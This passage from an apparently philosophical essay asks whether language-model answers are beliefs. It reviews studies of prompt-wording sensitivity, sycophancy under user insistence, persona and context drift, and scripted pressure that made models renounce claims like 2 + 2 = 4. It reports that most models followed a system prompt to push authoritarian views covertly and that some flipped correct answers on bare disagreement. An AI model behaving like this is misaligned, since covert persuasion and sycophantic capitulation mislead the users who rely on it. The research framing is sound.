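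The 0.20 is a shift in the mean answer, while the 0.03 is a shift in how often models give an authoritarian answer, so the two figures don't show that newer models are seven times steadier. Einwiller and colleagues also use questionnaires that mix authoritarian and anti-authoritarian statements. If reversing the options pulled a model towards "strongly agree", its authoritarian score would rise on the first kind of statement and fall on the second, and the average could stay the same. The 0.03 is therefore good evidence that option order hardly affects how authoritarian these models appear overall, but much weaker evidence that their individual answers stayed the same.

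### Saying no to both questions

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Haonan Huang (2026) put twenty moral dilemmas to ten more recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, over 1.3 million times, with data collection running into August 2026. One version of each question asked whether the model approved of a course of action, and another changed only the verb, asking whether the model opposed it. Anyone who approves should say yes to the first question and no to the second.

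When Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered without reasoning first, it mostly said "no", whether the question used "approve" or "oppose". When "yes" came before "no" in the instructions, the share of its answers that favoured the action was 91 percentage points lower under "approve" than under "oppose". By also swapping the order of "yes" and "no", Huang attributed 70 of those points to a preference for the word "no" and 21 to a preference for the last option. These estimates rest on fewer usable answers than Huang had planned, but the shortfall is unlikely to account for such a large effect. When the model reasoned before answering, the gap between the two wordings fell to about 21 points.

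Some newer models looked much better on this test. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, had a gap of only 8 points, which could be chance. But when Huang had the models answer with neutral labels, such as A for yes and B for no, and balanced the labels and their order, Luna leaned towards the affirmative answer by 42 points. It tended to approve when the question said "approve" and oppose when the question said "oppose". When Huang instead replaced the whole question with one about the opposite course of action, the leaning shrank to between 7 and 13 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Claude Opus 5 at its maximum reasoning setting showed only small effects of every kind.

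The averages matter less for belief than where the shifts occurred. They were largest on dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided, and they vanished where it had a firm view. Huang measured this firmness separately by having each model rate the courses of action on numerical scales, which gives a stance θ between −1 (firmly against the action) and 1 (firmly for it). Huang then models the probability that the model favours the action as

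*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± *m*) / *s*))

Here *m* is how far the wording shifts the model, up for one question and down for the other, and *s* is how gradually the answers change from no to yes as the model's stance θ rises. Suppose *m* and *s* are both 0.2. If the model is undecided (θ = 0), it favours the action with probability 0.73 under one wording and 0.27 under the other, so it will usually favour the action in one case and reject it in the other. If θ is 0.8, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.95. A shift of the same size is therefore likely to change the answer only when the model is close to undecided.

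A model can therefore look steady because the test contained few questions that were difficult for it. Gemini 3 Flash had an average gap near zero, but it came close to a tie on only three dilemmas. Huang's fit suggests that two large biases, towards the word "no" and towards the first option, were cancelling each other out.

### Unstable models or bad scoring?

Researchers may also create some of the instability when they score the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that scoring accounts for much of the instability earlier studies reported. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, including Google's Gemma-2, and three were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They put each question into twelve prompt templates. For multiple-choice questions,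 the templates differed in their instructions, in whether the options had letters or numbers, and in the required reply format.

Hua and colleagues scored the results both with the usual automatic methods and with another model. For multiple choice, the automatic method ignores what a model writes and compares the probabilities it gives to the options. For open questions, it compares strings of text, so on one benchmark "Fifty years" earns only half marks if the reference answer is "50 years". The other model was given the question, the correct answer and the reply, and judged whether the reply meant the same as the correct answer.

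On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the usual scoring method ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The standard deviation fell to 0.005 when a model judged the meaning of the replies. With this method, the four open models also kept nearly the same ranking across templates. The average correlation between rankings, which is 1 if the order never changes, rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

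Several checks support this result. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave almost the same figures as the first. On the mathematics benchmark, where the automatic scorer could already recognise equivalent expressions, the usual method also showed little sensitivity. Hua and colleagues also tested Llama-2, an older model, and its standard deviation fell from 0.14 to 0.02, so the stability isn't unique to recent models.

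The swing from 0.25 to 0.90 was therefore not a sign that Gemma-2 kept changing its mind. *Probable but Not Valid* adds that in models trained to follow instructions, the probabilities of the first token often don't match the answer the model then writes. This is a problem for the shortcut Hofweber and colleagues suggest for computing credences, because it counts only "yes" and "no". Their full definition avoids the problem by covering every reply that amounts to assent or dissent.

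Huang applied a similar remedy to the moral dilemmas, which have no answer key. The models said in their own words what they would do, and a second model recorded which course they had chosen. The models being tested committed to a course in 97.5% of replies. Judging models from two families agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both scored, and the stances they recorded had a median correlation of 0.87 with the numerical ratings. Huang concludes that the distortion comes from forcing a decision into a yes or no.

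This helps an evaluator who can choose how to ask. But a patient's family may well ask the hospital's model for a yes or no, and on the commitment view a speaker is as responsible for a one-word answer as for a paragraph, so the family can't be told afterwards that the answer didn't count.

### Stable accuracy and stable answers

Hua and colleagues show that average accuracy is stable, which may be all that someone choosing a model for a job needs to know. But on the commitment view, we assign beliefs one claim at a time, and individual answers can change a good deal while the average stays the same.

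Suppose a model answers 100 questions under two templates and gets 90 right each time. Its ten mistakes may fall on the same questions both times, or on ten different questions the second time, in which case 20 of the 100 answers switch between right and wrong while accuracy stays the same. In general, if accuracy is *a* under both templates and *a* is at least 0.5, the share of answers that switch between right and wrong can be anything from 0 to 2(1 − *a*).

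To check their judge, Hua and colleagues had three students mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. These marks show how many answers really changed. The last column gives the share of questions whose answers were either all correct or all incorrect.

| Benchmark | Questions | Model | Same verdict under all twelve templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
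| ARC-Challenge | School science | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Elementary science | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | Understanding long stories | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | Gemma-2 | 52% |
| All six | | | 73% |

The standard deviation fell to 0.005 for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge. Its accuracy was about 0.90 under every template, yet it got 7 of the 50 sampled questions right under some templates and wrong under others. The same happened on 24 of 50 questions in GPQA Diamond, and on 80 of 300 (27%) across all six benchmarks. Random token sampling can't explain this, because Hua and colleagues had the models pick the most likely token every time.

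The 27% is only a rough count of conflicting answers. The students marked ambiguous replies as wrong, so a model that answered clearly under one template and vaguely under another would appear to have changed its answer. The MATH templates also changed the worked examples before the question, not just the format. But the count also misses some conflicts, because different wrong answers are all simply marked wrong. A model could give twelve different wrong dates for a treaty and still count as perfectly consistent, so the 88% for SimpleQA may be too high.

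The multiple-choice templates also varied only mildly. The order of the options and the wording of the question stayed the same. In the nurse example, this would be like asking "Is it wrong?" twelve times with different instructions about how to reply, and never asking "Is it acceptable?"

### Which answers are stable?

On easy questions of fact, most answers stay the same when the format changes. Even Gemma-2, a small model from 2024, kept the same verdict on 80% to 86% of the elementary and school science questions, but on only about half of the hard ones. Difficulty depends on the model, so a stronger model should be more consistent on GPQA Diamond and start to become inconsistent on something harder. This is a prediction, because Hua and colleagues had people check individual answers from only two models, the newer from April 2025.

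The range is wider on contested opinions. In Huang's dilemmas, changing one verb could reverse nearly every answer or almost none, depending on the model, its reasoning setting and how close it was to a tie. Near-ties probably also explain the changed answers on hard factual questions, since a small change in the prompt can switch a model's answer when it gives two options similar probabilities. Hua and colleagues don't report those probabilities, so their data can't confirm this.

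If this is right, the objection to the commitment view is weak against the claim that a model believes Paris is the capital of France, and strongest on questions where the model is nearly undecided. Those probably include many of the moral and political questions on which people most want to know what a model thinks.

More capable models generally answer more consistently. Within the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, the larger models generally did better, and reasoning before answering removed most of the gap in Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Huang found that neither size nor release date reliably predicted which of the ten models were more consistent, and that at least one of wording, order or labels measurably affected every configuration.

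None of these studies tests one recent model on easy facts, hard facts and contested opinions by rewording the questions themselves and counting how many individual answers reverse. Rupprecht and colleagues come closest on paraphrase, but their models date from 2024 or earlier. Huang's models are much newer, but the evidence comes from twenty familiar dilemmas that may well have been in the training data.

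## How much do answers change with persona, context and pressure?

Rewording a question gives a model no new reason to change its answer. A persona, a long document or an argument with the user might give it one, so changed answers are harder to interpret in these cases. Suppose the hospital's model says that comforting lies to dying patients are wrong, and later says that they are acceptable. In between, one of these things happened:

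- A doctor showed it a survey in which most dying patients said they would want such a lie.
- The operator told it to speak as Rosa, the hospice nurse.
- It summarised a long novel about a kindly country doctor.
- A patient's son told it, without any argument, that its answer was mistaken.

The survey is evidence, so a believer should take it into account. An actor who plays Rosa hasn't changed her mind. The objection works only if a sincere answer gives way to a conflicting sincere answer for no good reason, and the novel and the son are more likely to be such cases.

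### Evidence and insistence

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested separately how four small open models respond to insistence and to evidence. When a model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. When it answered incorrectly, it received a reference note, such as an encyclopedia entry naming Max Bruch as the composer of a concerto that the model had credited to Tchaikovsky. Insistence made the models abandon 17% to 74% of their correct answers, depending on the model. The notes led them to correct 54% to 64% of their wrong ones. In the two Llama models, insistence overturned correct answers more often than evidence corrected wrong ones, although the rates come from different questions.

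A model can be justified in changing its answer even if the new answer is false, because good sources are sometimes wrong. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) therefore judge a change by the support available when the model made it. They gave four recent models multiple-choice questions along with a claim that favoured a wrong answer. The models responded roughly as a sensible person would. They adopted the wrong answer far more often when the claim came from an expert or a reference work than when it came from the user, and more often when the prompt gave the source a better record of accuracy. When the user and a trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided more often with the source.

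The usual explanation for sycophancy, a model's excessive agreement with its user, is that training rewards models for pleasing people. Shapira and colleagues tested this by telling the models that only an independent grader would see their answers. The user's false claim affected the answers about as much as when the models weren't told this. At least on factual questions, the models seem to treat the user's word as evidence and give it too much weight.

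A model that rarely changes its answer may be ignoring evidence. In another test, half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions that the model had got wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 only 21%. When the suggestion came from a credible source instead, the rates rose to 98% and 27%. Someone answerable for a claim has to withdraw it when shown good evidence against it, so on the commitment view Opus 5's steadiness is partly a fault.

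### Playing a part

Einwiller and colleagues also ran their questionnaires with an authoritarian system prompt (standing instructions from the operator). Fifteen of the 17 models agreed more with authoritarian statements, and most moved from disagreeing on average to agreeing. YandexGPT 5 hardly changed, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which refused to follow the prompt, agreed slightly less than before. The prompt also had a large effect on everyday writing tasks about political issues.

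The prompt told the models to push authoritarian views secretly. A press officer with similar instructions would say many things she doesn't believe, and nobody who knew about the instructions would take her statements as sincere. The experiment is good evidence that most models obey a malicious operator. It would also be evidence about the models' beliefs if they kept defending authoritarian views after the operator removed the prompt.

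Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for signs that playing a role changes what a model believes as well as what it says. They had models speak as historical figures such as Darwin, and tested false claims that the figure would have accepted, such as that light travels through a substance called the aether. They used a probe to score how strongly a model's internal activity marked each claim as true, on a scale where ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones 1. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers for each figure. The model adopted the figure's identity almost every time, but scores for the false claims rose by only 0.05. When a user said that many experts disagreed, the model stood by only 14% of the false claims.

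A more thorough method was to train the model on a description of the character's outlook and on reflections written in character. Probe scores for the false claims then rose by 0.12, and the model defended 62% of the claims. The defence rates matter more than the probe scores, because readiness to defend a claim is part of being committed to it. A model that usually defends the existence of the aether is harder to dismiss as merely reciting than one that gives up the claim at the first challenge. The difference between playing a part and having a character may therefore be a matter of degree. Whether each character has beliefs of its own is a separate question.

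A conversation can also lead a model to play a role without any instruction to do so. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed to Google's Gemma 3 a conversation in which an assistant comes to describe itself as a god. By the end, an internal measure that had separated true answers from false ones was reversed for questions on that topic, although it still worked for basic science. Science fiction that the prompt clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect. We therefore can't assume that a model's internal state is unchanged whenever its answers look like role-play.

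### Long conversations and long books

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, gave them a long task, and asked the question again. In one task, two models debated moral dilemmas and whether to comply with risky requests. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed 55% of its stated positions and Claude Sonnet 4 had changed 25%. When the other model used a set persuasion technique, GPT-5 changed up to 73%. These exchanges contained arguments, so some of the changes may have been reasonable.

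Six models took sides on 51 survey questions, on subjects such as gun control and plastic bags, once before and once after reading political texts of up to 80,000 words. Grok 4 changed 27% of its answers, and the others changed between 7% and 18%. The answers tended to move towards the politics of the text, which random variation would not explain. But the percentages also include answers that would have changed if the researchers had asked twice with no reading in between.

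The texts were only in Grok 4's prompt, so a new conversation would start without their influence. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by Geng, wrongly describes the model as having been trained on them.

A political book may also contain good reasons to change one's mind. To test this, Geng and colleagues blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each survey question, for two of the models. The shifts did not consistently shrink, and they conclude that the text's general framing has more influence than specific information. This is suggestive, but they chose the sentences by similarity of meaning, not by relevance as evidence. For example, a chapter on the limits of state power is relevant to gun control even if it never mentions guns.

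The models' actions could also change more than their stated answers, which resembles Martin's avowal gap. After researching a topic on the web, GPT-5 changed under 2% of its stated answers but about 10% of its choices in tasks where each option implied a political position.

Answers can drift even when a model is given no reading material or arguments. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) had models silently pick one of ten items for a guessing game, and checked after each turn which item it was. The pick changed at rates from 17% to 100%, depending on the model and the task. However, the model never stated its choice and may never have made one, so this result is compatible with the commitment view.

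### What a flip rate hides

The patient's son offers no evidence beyond his own opinion. Researchers usually measure how models respond to people like him with a flip rate, the share of answers that change after pushback. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) shows how much information this rate leaves out, using about 760,000 trials on eleven models, most of them without reasoning. Each trial replays a question and the model's own answer, adds one line from the user, and asks for the answer again. A matched control leaves out the user's line. The control matters because models sometimes change an answer just from being asked again, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in up to 26% of cases on hard arithmetic.

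One of their 240 short moral cases concerns a person who poured water on an open wound to clean it. Claude Sonnet 5 called this acceptable in all 21 preliminary runs and again in the control. When the user claimed to be fairly confident that the act was wrong, the model said it was wrong.

The request for a final answer came in three forms: a free reply ending in a verdict, a yes-or-no question, and a choice between lettered options. Huang and Zhang balanced each form by varying the order of the options, the letters attached to them, or the wording. The yes-or-no version asked about either "wrong" or "acceptable", much as Huang's dilemmas used "approve" or "oppose". A consistent model says yes to exactly one, so the measure

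β = P(yes | "wrong?") + P(yes | "acceptable?") − 1

should be zero. Suppose a model that has called an act wrong says yes to "wrong?" with probability 0.7 and to "acceptable?" with probability 0.3. Under pressure, these fall to 0.5 and 0.2, so β falls from 0 to −0.3. A researcher who asked only "wrong?" would see the model's support for its verdict drop by 20 points. One who asked only "acceptable?" would see it rise by 10. Averaging the two gives a drop of 5 points, and the rest is a growing preference for the word "no". Pressure did push the real models towards "no", by as much as 26 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6.

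The wording of the pushback mattered just as much. The table shows how many percentage points each line of pushback added to the control's flip rate when the models replied freely to the moral cases.

| Model | User is fairly confident of the opposite verdict | User doesn't think the answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 22 |
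| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 15 |

Across ten models, the ranking under opinions had almost no correlation with the ranking under challenges (−0.01), even though a user who rejects one of the two possible verdicts is in effect supporting the other. The user's lines differ in confidence, but Sonnet 4.6 responded strongly to the weaker line and hardly at all to the stronger one, which a model that weighed them only as evidence should not do.

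As with rewording, the effect was largest where a model was nearly undecided. Sonnet 5's flip rate rose by 92 percentage points on its ten closest cases and by 17.5 on those where all 21 preliminary runs had agreed. A flip in a close case may be reasonable. Suppose the user is twice as likely to hold an opinion if it is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a credence on evidence, hearing the user disagree should lower a credence of 0.55 to 0.38, which changes the answer, but a credence of 0.95 only to 0.90. Flips in cases where the model had seemed certain, like the wound, are therefore much better evidence of instability.

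*Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* proposes a related standard under which a model, however deferential, should not give way more often when it is more confident. By this standard, the steep rise near a tie counts in the models' favour.

On arithmetic problems, Huang and Zhang could also check whether a flip was an improvement. Sonnet 4.6 often recalculated when challenged and gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones. When the user stated the opposite opinion, Haiku 4.5 changed its answer in 98% of the replies that contained no visible calculation, and gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. A flip rate does not distinguish between these two patterns, although Sonnet 4.6 was doing what an answerable speaker should do.

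One line of pushback had almost no effect on two models. It had no measurable effect on Opus 5's answers to the moral cases, even the closest ones, and GPT-6 Astra changed its usual answer in 2 of 24,000 trials. This is a mild test, but it shows that some current models don't give way to a user who merely disagrees.

Users can also influence answers by saying who they are. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor (2026)* reports that six models' answers to partisan survey questions changed little when the user claimed to be a student, a retiree or an ordinary American. The answers changed much more when there were signs of the user's party, although a user's party is not a reason for or against any policy.

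### Giving up 2 + 2 = 4

So far, the pressure has mostly worked on questions where a model might have had doubts. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, chose claims on which there should be none. A core belief, in their sense, is one that many others depend on, so that giving it up would force a person to revise much of what she thinks. They tried to make models abandon five claims:

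- The Earth is round.
- The Apollo Moon landings happened.
- Madrid is the capital of Spain.
- Evolution is true.
- 2 + 2 = 4.

They tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and eight successors in February 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model had five fresh conversations about each claim, following a script of up to twenty turns. The user questioned whether a language model can know anything, appealed to trust and friendship, criticised the way the model argued, and exploited its earlier concessions, none of which was evidence about the Earth or arithmetic.

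Every model could be led to withdraw its claim. The older ones typically gave way within three to eight turns, often to personal appeals alone. Several newer models resisted those appeals and pointed out the flaws in the user's reasoning, but eventually gave way to arguments about their own knowledge. They first granted that their confidence came only from training data, then accepted that they were in no position to reject the particular falsehood. A model could instead have admitted that it couldn't answer the argument and kept its claim anyway, but none of those that gave way did so.

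Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way at a turn if it did so in any of the five runs, which makes failures easy to find. A model that gave way in 13% of conversations would do so at least once in five independent runs about half the time. They say they establish only that failures occur, and do not estimate how often.

Sokol and colleagues also count suspending judgement and endorsing the falsehood as the same outcome. A philosophy student who can't answer a sceptical argument may say that she doesn't really know the Earth is round, yet still act as if it is. Saying that the Earth is flat is much stranger. Some models did say this, but the published summary doesn't separate the two outcomes. They also didn't try the script on people, so we don't know how many would hold out for twenty turns.

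In the supplement to the paper's first version, Sokol and colleagues report that the newer models were harder to sway. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted on all five claims, and GPT-5.2 did not give way in any of 65 turns. The researchers then used the system prompt to give GPT-5.2 a "friendly" personality and argued with it about the Moon landings. After long pressure, it withdrew its claim that the landings had happened and said that, if forced to name a credence, it would give 50%.

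Sokol and colleagues infer that the model's earlier firmness was a rhetorical habit that a persona can switch off. This case is more troubling than the authoritarian prompt, because an instruction to be friendly has nothing to do with the Moon. But it involves only one persona and one claim, and the revised paper reports that GPT-5.2 could also back down without the persona, so the friendliness may have made little difference.

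Some models changed back. Gemini 3 Pro stated that evolution is false, but when the user pressed it to repeat this without caveats, it refused and disowned its earlier statement. On the assent version of the commitment view, it changed its belief twice in a few turns. On the status version, it took on a commitment it shouldn't have and then withdrew it, as a speaker answerable for her claims should.

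### Which changes count against the commitment view?

The response to the authoritarian prompt shows obedience, and the historical characters that models dropped when challenged show role-play. A model with settled beliefs could do both. Corrections after good evidence don't support the objection either. Nor does suspending judgement, because the model withdraws its answer without giving a conflicting one.

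The flips on moral cases that a model had seemed certain about do bear on whether its statements are its beliefs, because nobody had assigned it a role and the user gave no argument. Drift after reading a text is also relevant, to the extent that the text's framing, rather than its arguments, caused the change. Outright statements that the Earth is flat are weaker evidence than they seem, because the user had demanded them, and people also say things they don't believe to end an argument.

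Defenders of the commitment view can answer even the best of these cases with a reply that wasn't available for rewording. Because the model gave its answers one after the other, they can say that it believed the first until the user spoke and the second afterwards. People also change their minds for bad reasons, and we still count what they end up with as beliefs. The reply is weaker, however, because a fresh instance asked the same question a minute later will probably give the original answer again.

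## Which of the conflicting answers would be the belief?

A defender of the commitment view can say that a model changed its mind only if one answer came after the other. If eight people ask eight fresh instances the same question at the same moment, each in different words, no answer replaces another. The defender then has to say which of the conflicting answers is the model's belief, or explain why she doesn't need to.

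### The argument in steps

Let *p* be the claim that it is wrong for a nurse to tell a dying patient a comforting lie. The objection then runs as follows:

1. If the commitment view is true, a speaker believes whatever it sincerely avows.
2. The same model sincerely avows *p* in reply to one prompt and not-*p* in reply to another that asks the same thing.
3. Nothing in the two avowals makes one of them a better candidate for the model's belief than the other.
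4. So the commitment view must pick one of them arbitrarily, say that the model believes both *p* and not-*p*, or say that it believes neither.
5. An arbitrary choice reveals nothing about the model. If it believes both, we still can't say what it thinks about nurses and lies. If it believes neither, it has avowed things it doesn't believe.
6. So the model's answers about *p* are not its beliefs.

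Step 2 is false for many questions, such as easy factual ones, where rewording rarely changes the answer. A defender might therefore say that a model believes what it avows only when its avowals agree. But then an avowal alone is not enough for belief, and the defender has to say how much agreement is needed and across which prompts.

The possible replies deny different steps.

| Reply | What it denies |
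|---|---|
| Belief is a hidden state, and answers are only evidence of it. | Step 1: an avowal does not fix a belief. |
| The prompts asked different things, or the model was playing a part. | Step 2: the sincere answers don't conflict. |
| The answers came from different believers. | Step 2: no single speaker gave both. |
| One answer counts for more, because its wording is plainer, because it is more common, or because the model endorses it on reflection. | Step 3: the answers are not equal candidates. |
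| There may be no yes-or-no fact about what the model believes. | Step 4: the three options are not the only ones. |
| A speaker can be committed to claims that contradict each other. | Step 5: saying that the model believes both is acceptable. |

Differences in meaning between the prompts sometimes explain the conflicting answers, because few paraphrases match exactly. To many English speakers "unacceptable" sounds harsher than "wrong", and a model that called the lie wrong but not unacceptable might be drawing that distinction. But some models also change their answer when the order of two options is reversed, which doesn't change what either option means.

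### Eight prompts and three rules

Suppose a researcher asks a model eight versions of the question, using 100 fresh instances for each version. As before, an act is acceptable if and only if it is not wrong, so "yes" always means that the lie is wrong. The figures are invented.

| | Prompt | Share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it wrong for a nurse to tell a dying patient a comforting lie? | 0.92 |
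| 2 | Does a nurse who tells a dying patient a comforting lie do something wrong? | 0.85 |
| 3 | Would a nurse be wrong to tell a dying patient a comforting lie? | 0.80 |
| 4 | Is it unacceptable for a nurse to tell a dying patient a comforting lie? | 0.35 |
| 5 | Does a nurse who tells a dying patient a comforting lie do something unacceptable? | 0.30 |
| 6 | A nurse tells a dying patient a comforting lie. Is that wrong? | 0.75 |
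| 7 | A nurse tells a dying patient a comforting lie. Is that unacceptable? | 0.20 |
| 8 | Is it false that a nurse's comforting lie to a dying patient is acceptable? | 0.15 |

Chance can't explain a spread this wide. With 100 runs per prompt, random sampling rarely moves a rate by more than about ten percentage points.

The researcher could count the answer to the plainest wording as the belief. Prompt 1 is short and direct, and 92% of the replies to it are "yes", so by this rule the model believes that the lie is wrong. The rule is sensible for people, since someone who says "no" to prompt 8 may have lost track of the negatives. But prompt 4 differs from prompt 1 by one word and is nearly as plain, and most replies to it are "no". People will also disagree about which wording is plainest. Hofweber and colleagues use "Is it the case that *p*?", which a patient's family would be unlikely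 to use. And a researcher who had asked only prompt 8 would report that the model believes the lie is acceptable.

Counting one answer per prompt gives a tie, four to four. One more prompt would break the tie, and the researcher could decide the result by choosing whether to write "wrong" or "unacceptable" in it. Counting every reply instead gives "yes" a majority, 432 to 368.

Voting can also go wrong when there are no ties. Suppose the researcher asks three related questions in three styles, and the model's answers are consistent within each style.

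| Style | Did the nurse lie to the patient? | Is it always wrong for a nurse to lie to a patient? | Did the nurse act wrongly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Formal | Yes | No | No |
| Chatty | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the majority answer to each question counts as the model's belief, then the model believes that the nurse lied, that such lies are always wrong, and that she did nothing wrong. A rule meant to find the one belief behind conflicting answers can produce a contradiction that was not present in any of the styles. Political philosophers call this problem the discursive dilemma when it arises in committees.

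Averaging avoids this problem. The shares of "yes" in the three columns are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, and a coherent believer could have those three credences. The average for the eight prompts is 4.32 / 8 = 0.54, which looks like the credence of a nearly undecided model.

But the average depends on which prompts the researcher puts in the pool. The four that use "wrong" average 0.83, and the other four average 0.25. If prompts like the first group make up a share *w* of the pool, the average will be about

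0.83*w* + 0.25(1 − *w*)

If there are two "wrong" prompts for every one of the others, this comes to 0.64, and if the proportions are reversed, it comes to 0.44. A researcher who used the first mix would say that the model leans towards *p*, while one who used the second would say that the same model leans against it.

The researcher could weight each prompt by how often people use it. The result would be useful to a hospital because it predicts how often visitors will hear a "yes". But it is an odd measure of belief. If visitors began to say "unacceptable" more often, the model's measured credence would fall, even though the model hadn't changed and nobody had learned anything new about lying.

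The average also isn't something the model avowed, since no instance stated a credence of 0.54 that anyone could ask it to defend. None of the eight prompts even has a "yes" rate near 0.54. A second model that said "yes" 54% of the time to every prompt would have the same average, but it would be close to undecided on each wording, while the first model usually takes a side that depends on the wording. Someone who thinks the average measures a belief is treating the answers as evidence of something behind them, and so denies step 1.

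### Asking the model how confident it is

Researchers can also ask a model directly for its credence in a claim. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, examine whether this or any other common method would detect a model's credences if it had them. They take credences to be real mental states that help explain behaviour, and they think it plausible but unproven that models have them.

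They argue that a single reported figure is not a reliable guide to a model's credence. Even if the model has a credence, random sampling makes it a matter of chance whether one reply states it correctly. Repeating the question should help. If nearly all of 100 runs give figures between 93% and 97%, the answers resemble those of a person who is about 95% sure but doesn't always say exactly 95%.

The researcher can also repeat the plain question and count the answers, as in the table of eight prompts. The count depends on the temperature and on a cutoff called top-p, which limits the draw to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, and the only possible replies are "Yes" and "No". For prompt 1, "Yes" has a probability of 0.92 and passes the threshold alone, so every run now gives "Yes" and the model looks certain, though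 only the sampling setting has changed. For prompt 2, "Yes" has only 0.85, so "No" stays in the draw and the rate of "Yes" answers doesn't change.

Keeling and Street think researchers can deal with this distortion by sampling answers with no cutoff and at the temperature used in training, usually 1. They think a deeper problem is that no one has explained how a credence would come to be reflected in the spread of answers. They accept that someone may explain this, and advise caution until then.

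Third, they criticize any rule that calculates credences from token probabilities. One such rule is essentially the formula of Hofweber and colleagues, which divides the probability of assent by the combined probability of assent and dissent. The formula sensibly leaves out a stray reply such as "triangle", but it also leaves out "probably" and "unsure", which express an attitude to the question just as "yes" does. If these replies are included, there is no obvious way to turn a 70% probability of "Yes" and a 12% probability of "probably" into one number.

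Every such rule must also specify a prompt. Since prompts with the same meaning can produce different probabilities, Keeling and Street object that the rule "arbitrarily privileges" one of them. This objection applies step 3 to credences. They briefly consider pooling the answers to many equivalent prompts, but say that this would need its own theoretical justification, which the 0.54 so far lacks.

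A commitment theorist can dismiss some of these worries. She doesn't need to explain how credences cause answers, because she doesn't treat the answers as signs of a separate state. But she still has to answer the objection about equivalent prompts, because it doesn't depend on any theory of what credences are.

### People do it too

People also contradict themselves when the wording or occasion changes, and we don't usually conclude that they have no beliefs. If the six steps are a good argument about models, they should also be a good argument about people, which suggests that one of the steps is false.

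People often give a different answer when asked the same question again. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) reports that interviewers in 1980 asked the same Americans twice, six months apart, about relations with Russia and about cutting government services. Only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. Surveys with more rounds suggest that nearly all of this instability is random and that few of these people had changed their minds.

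The order of the questions also affects people's answers. In one Cold War experiment, 37% of respondents were willing to let communist reporters into the United States, but 73% were willing when interviewers first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters. The earlier question brings fairness to mind, and fairness is a reason to admit the Russians, so the differing answers are less of a problem than they seem.

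Zaller and Feldman explain such results by supposing that most people hold opposing considerations on most issues and answer from whichever come to mind. One teacher in their study wanted more government spending in May, because the schools were in crisis. A month later the teacher wanted cuts, because government was too big, and didn't mention the schools. If 80% of someone's considerations favour one side, and she answers each time from one picked at random, she will take that side in about 80% of interviews. They conclude that most opinions have "both a central tendency and a variance".

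They also report Tourangeau and colleagues' finding that earlier questions shifted answers by an average of 19 percentage points among people who had mixed feelings about an issue and considered it very important. Earlier questions had no effect on other people. Huang similarly found that the wording of a dilemma mattered most where the model was nearly undecided.

People will even defend answers they never gave. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. The experimenters had covered part of the form with a lightly glued slip of paper. When a participant folded the page over, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of email should be forbidden now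 seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenters then asked each participant to explain three answers, two of which had been reversed.

Participants missed slightly more than half of the reversals, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. Three raters who didn't know the participants' original views judged that 53% of participants argued unequivocally for the opposite view at least once. People noticed reversals more often when they had given a stronger rating, but they still missed about a third of them at the two ends of the scale.

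Hall and colleagues are reluctant to say that these attitudes were not real. Half of the participants had answered questions about the most prominent moral issues in the Swedish news, and it would be strange if so many people had no views on them. But the experiment is not much like rewording a prompt, because the participants were looking at a form with their own marks on it, which is normally excellent evidence of what a person has just said. The equivalent for a model would be to edit its earlier answer in the conversation and ask it to explain the edited answer.

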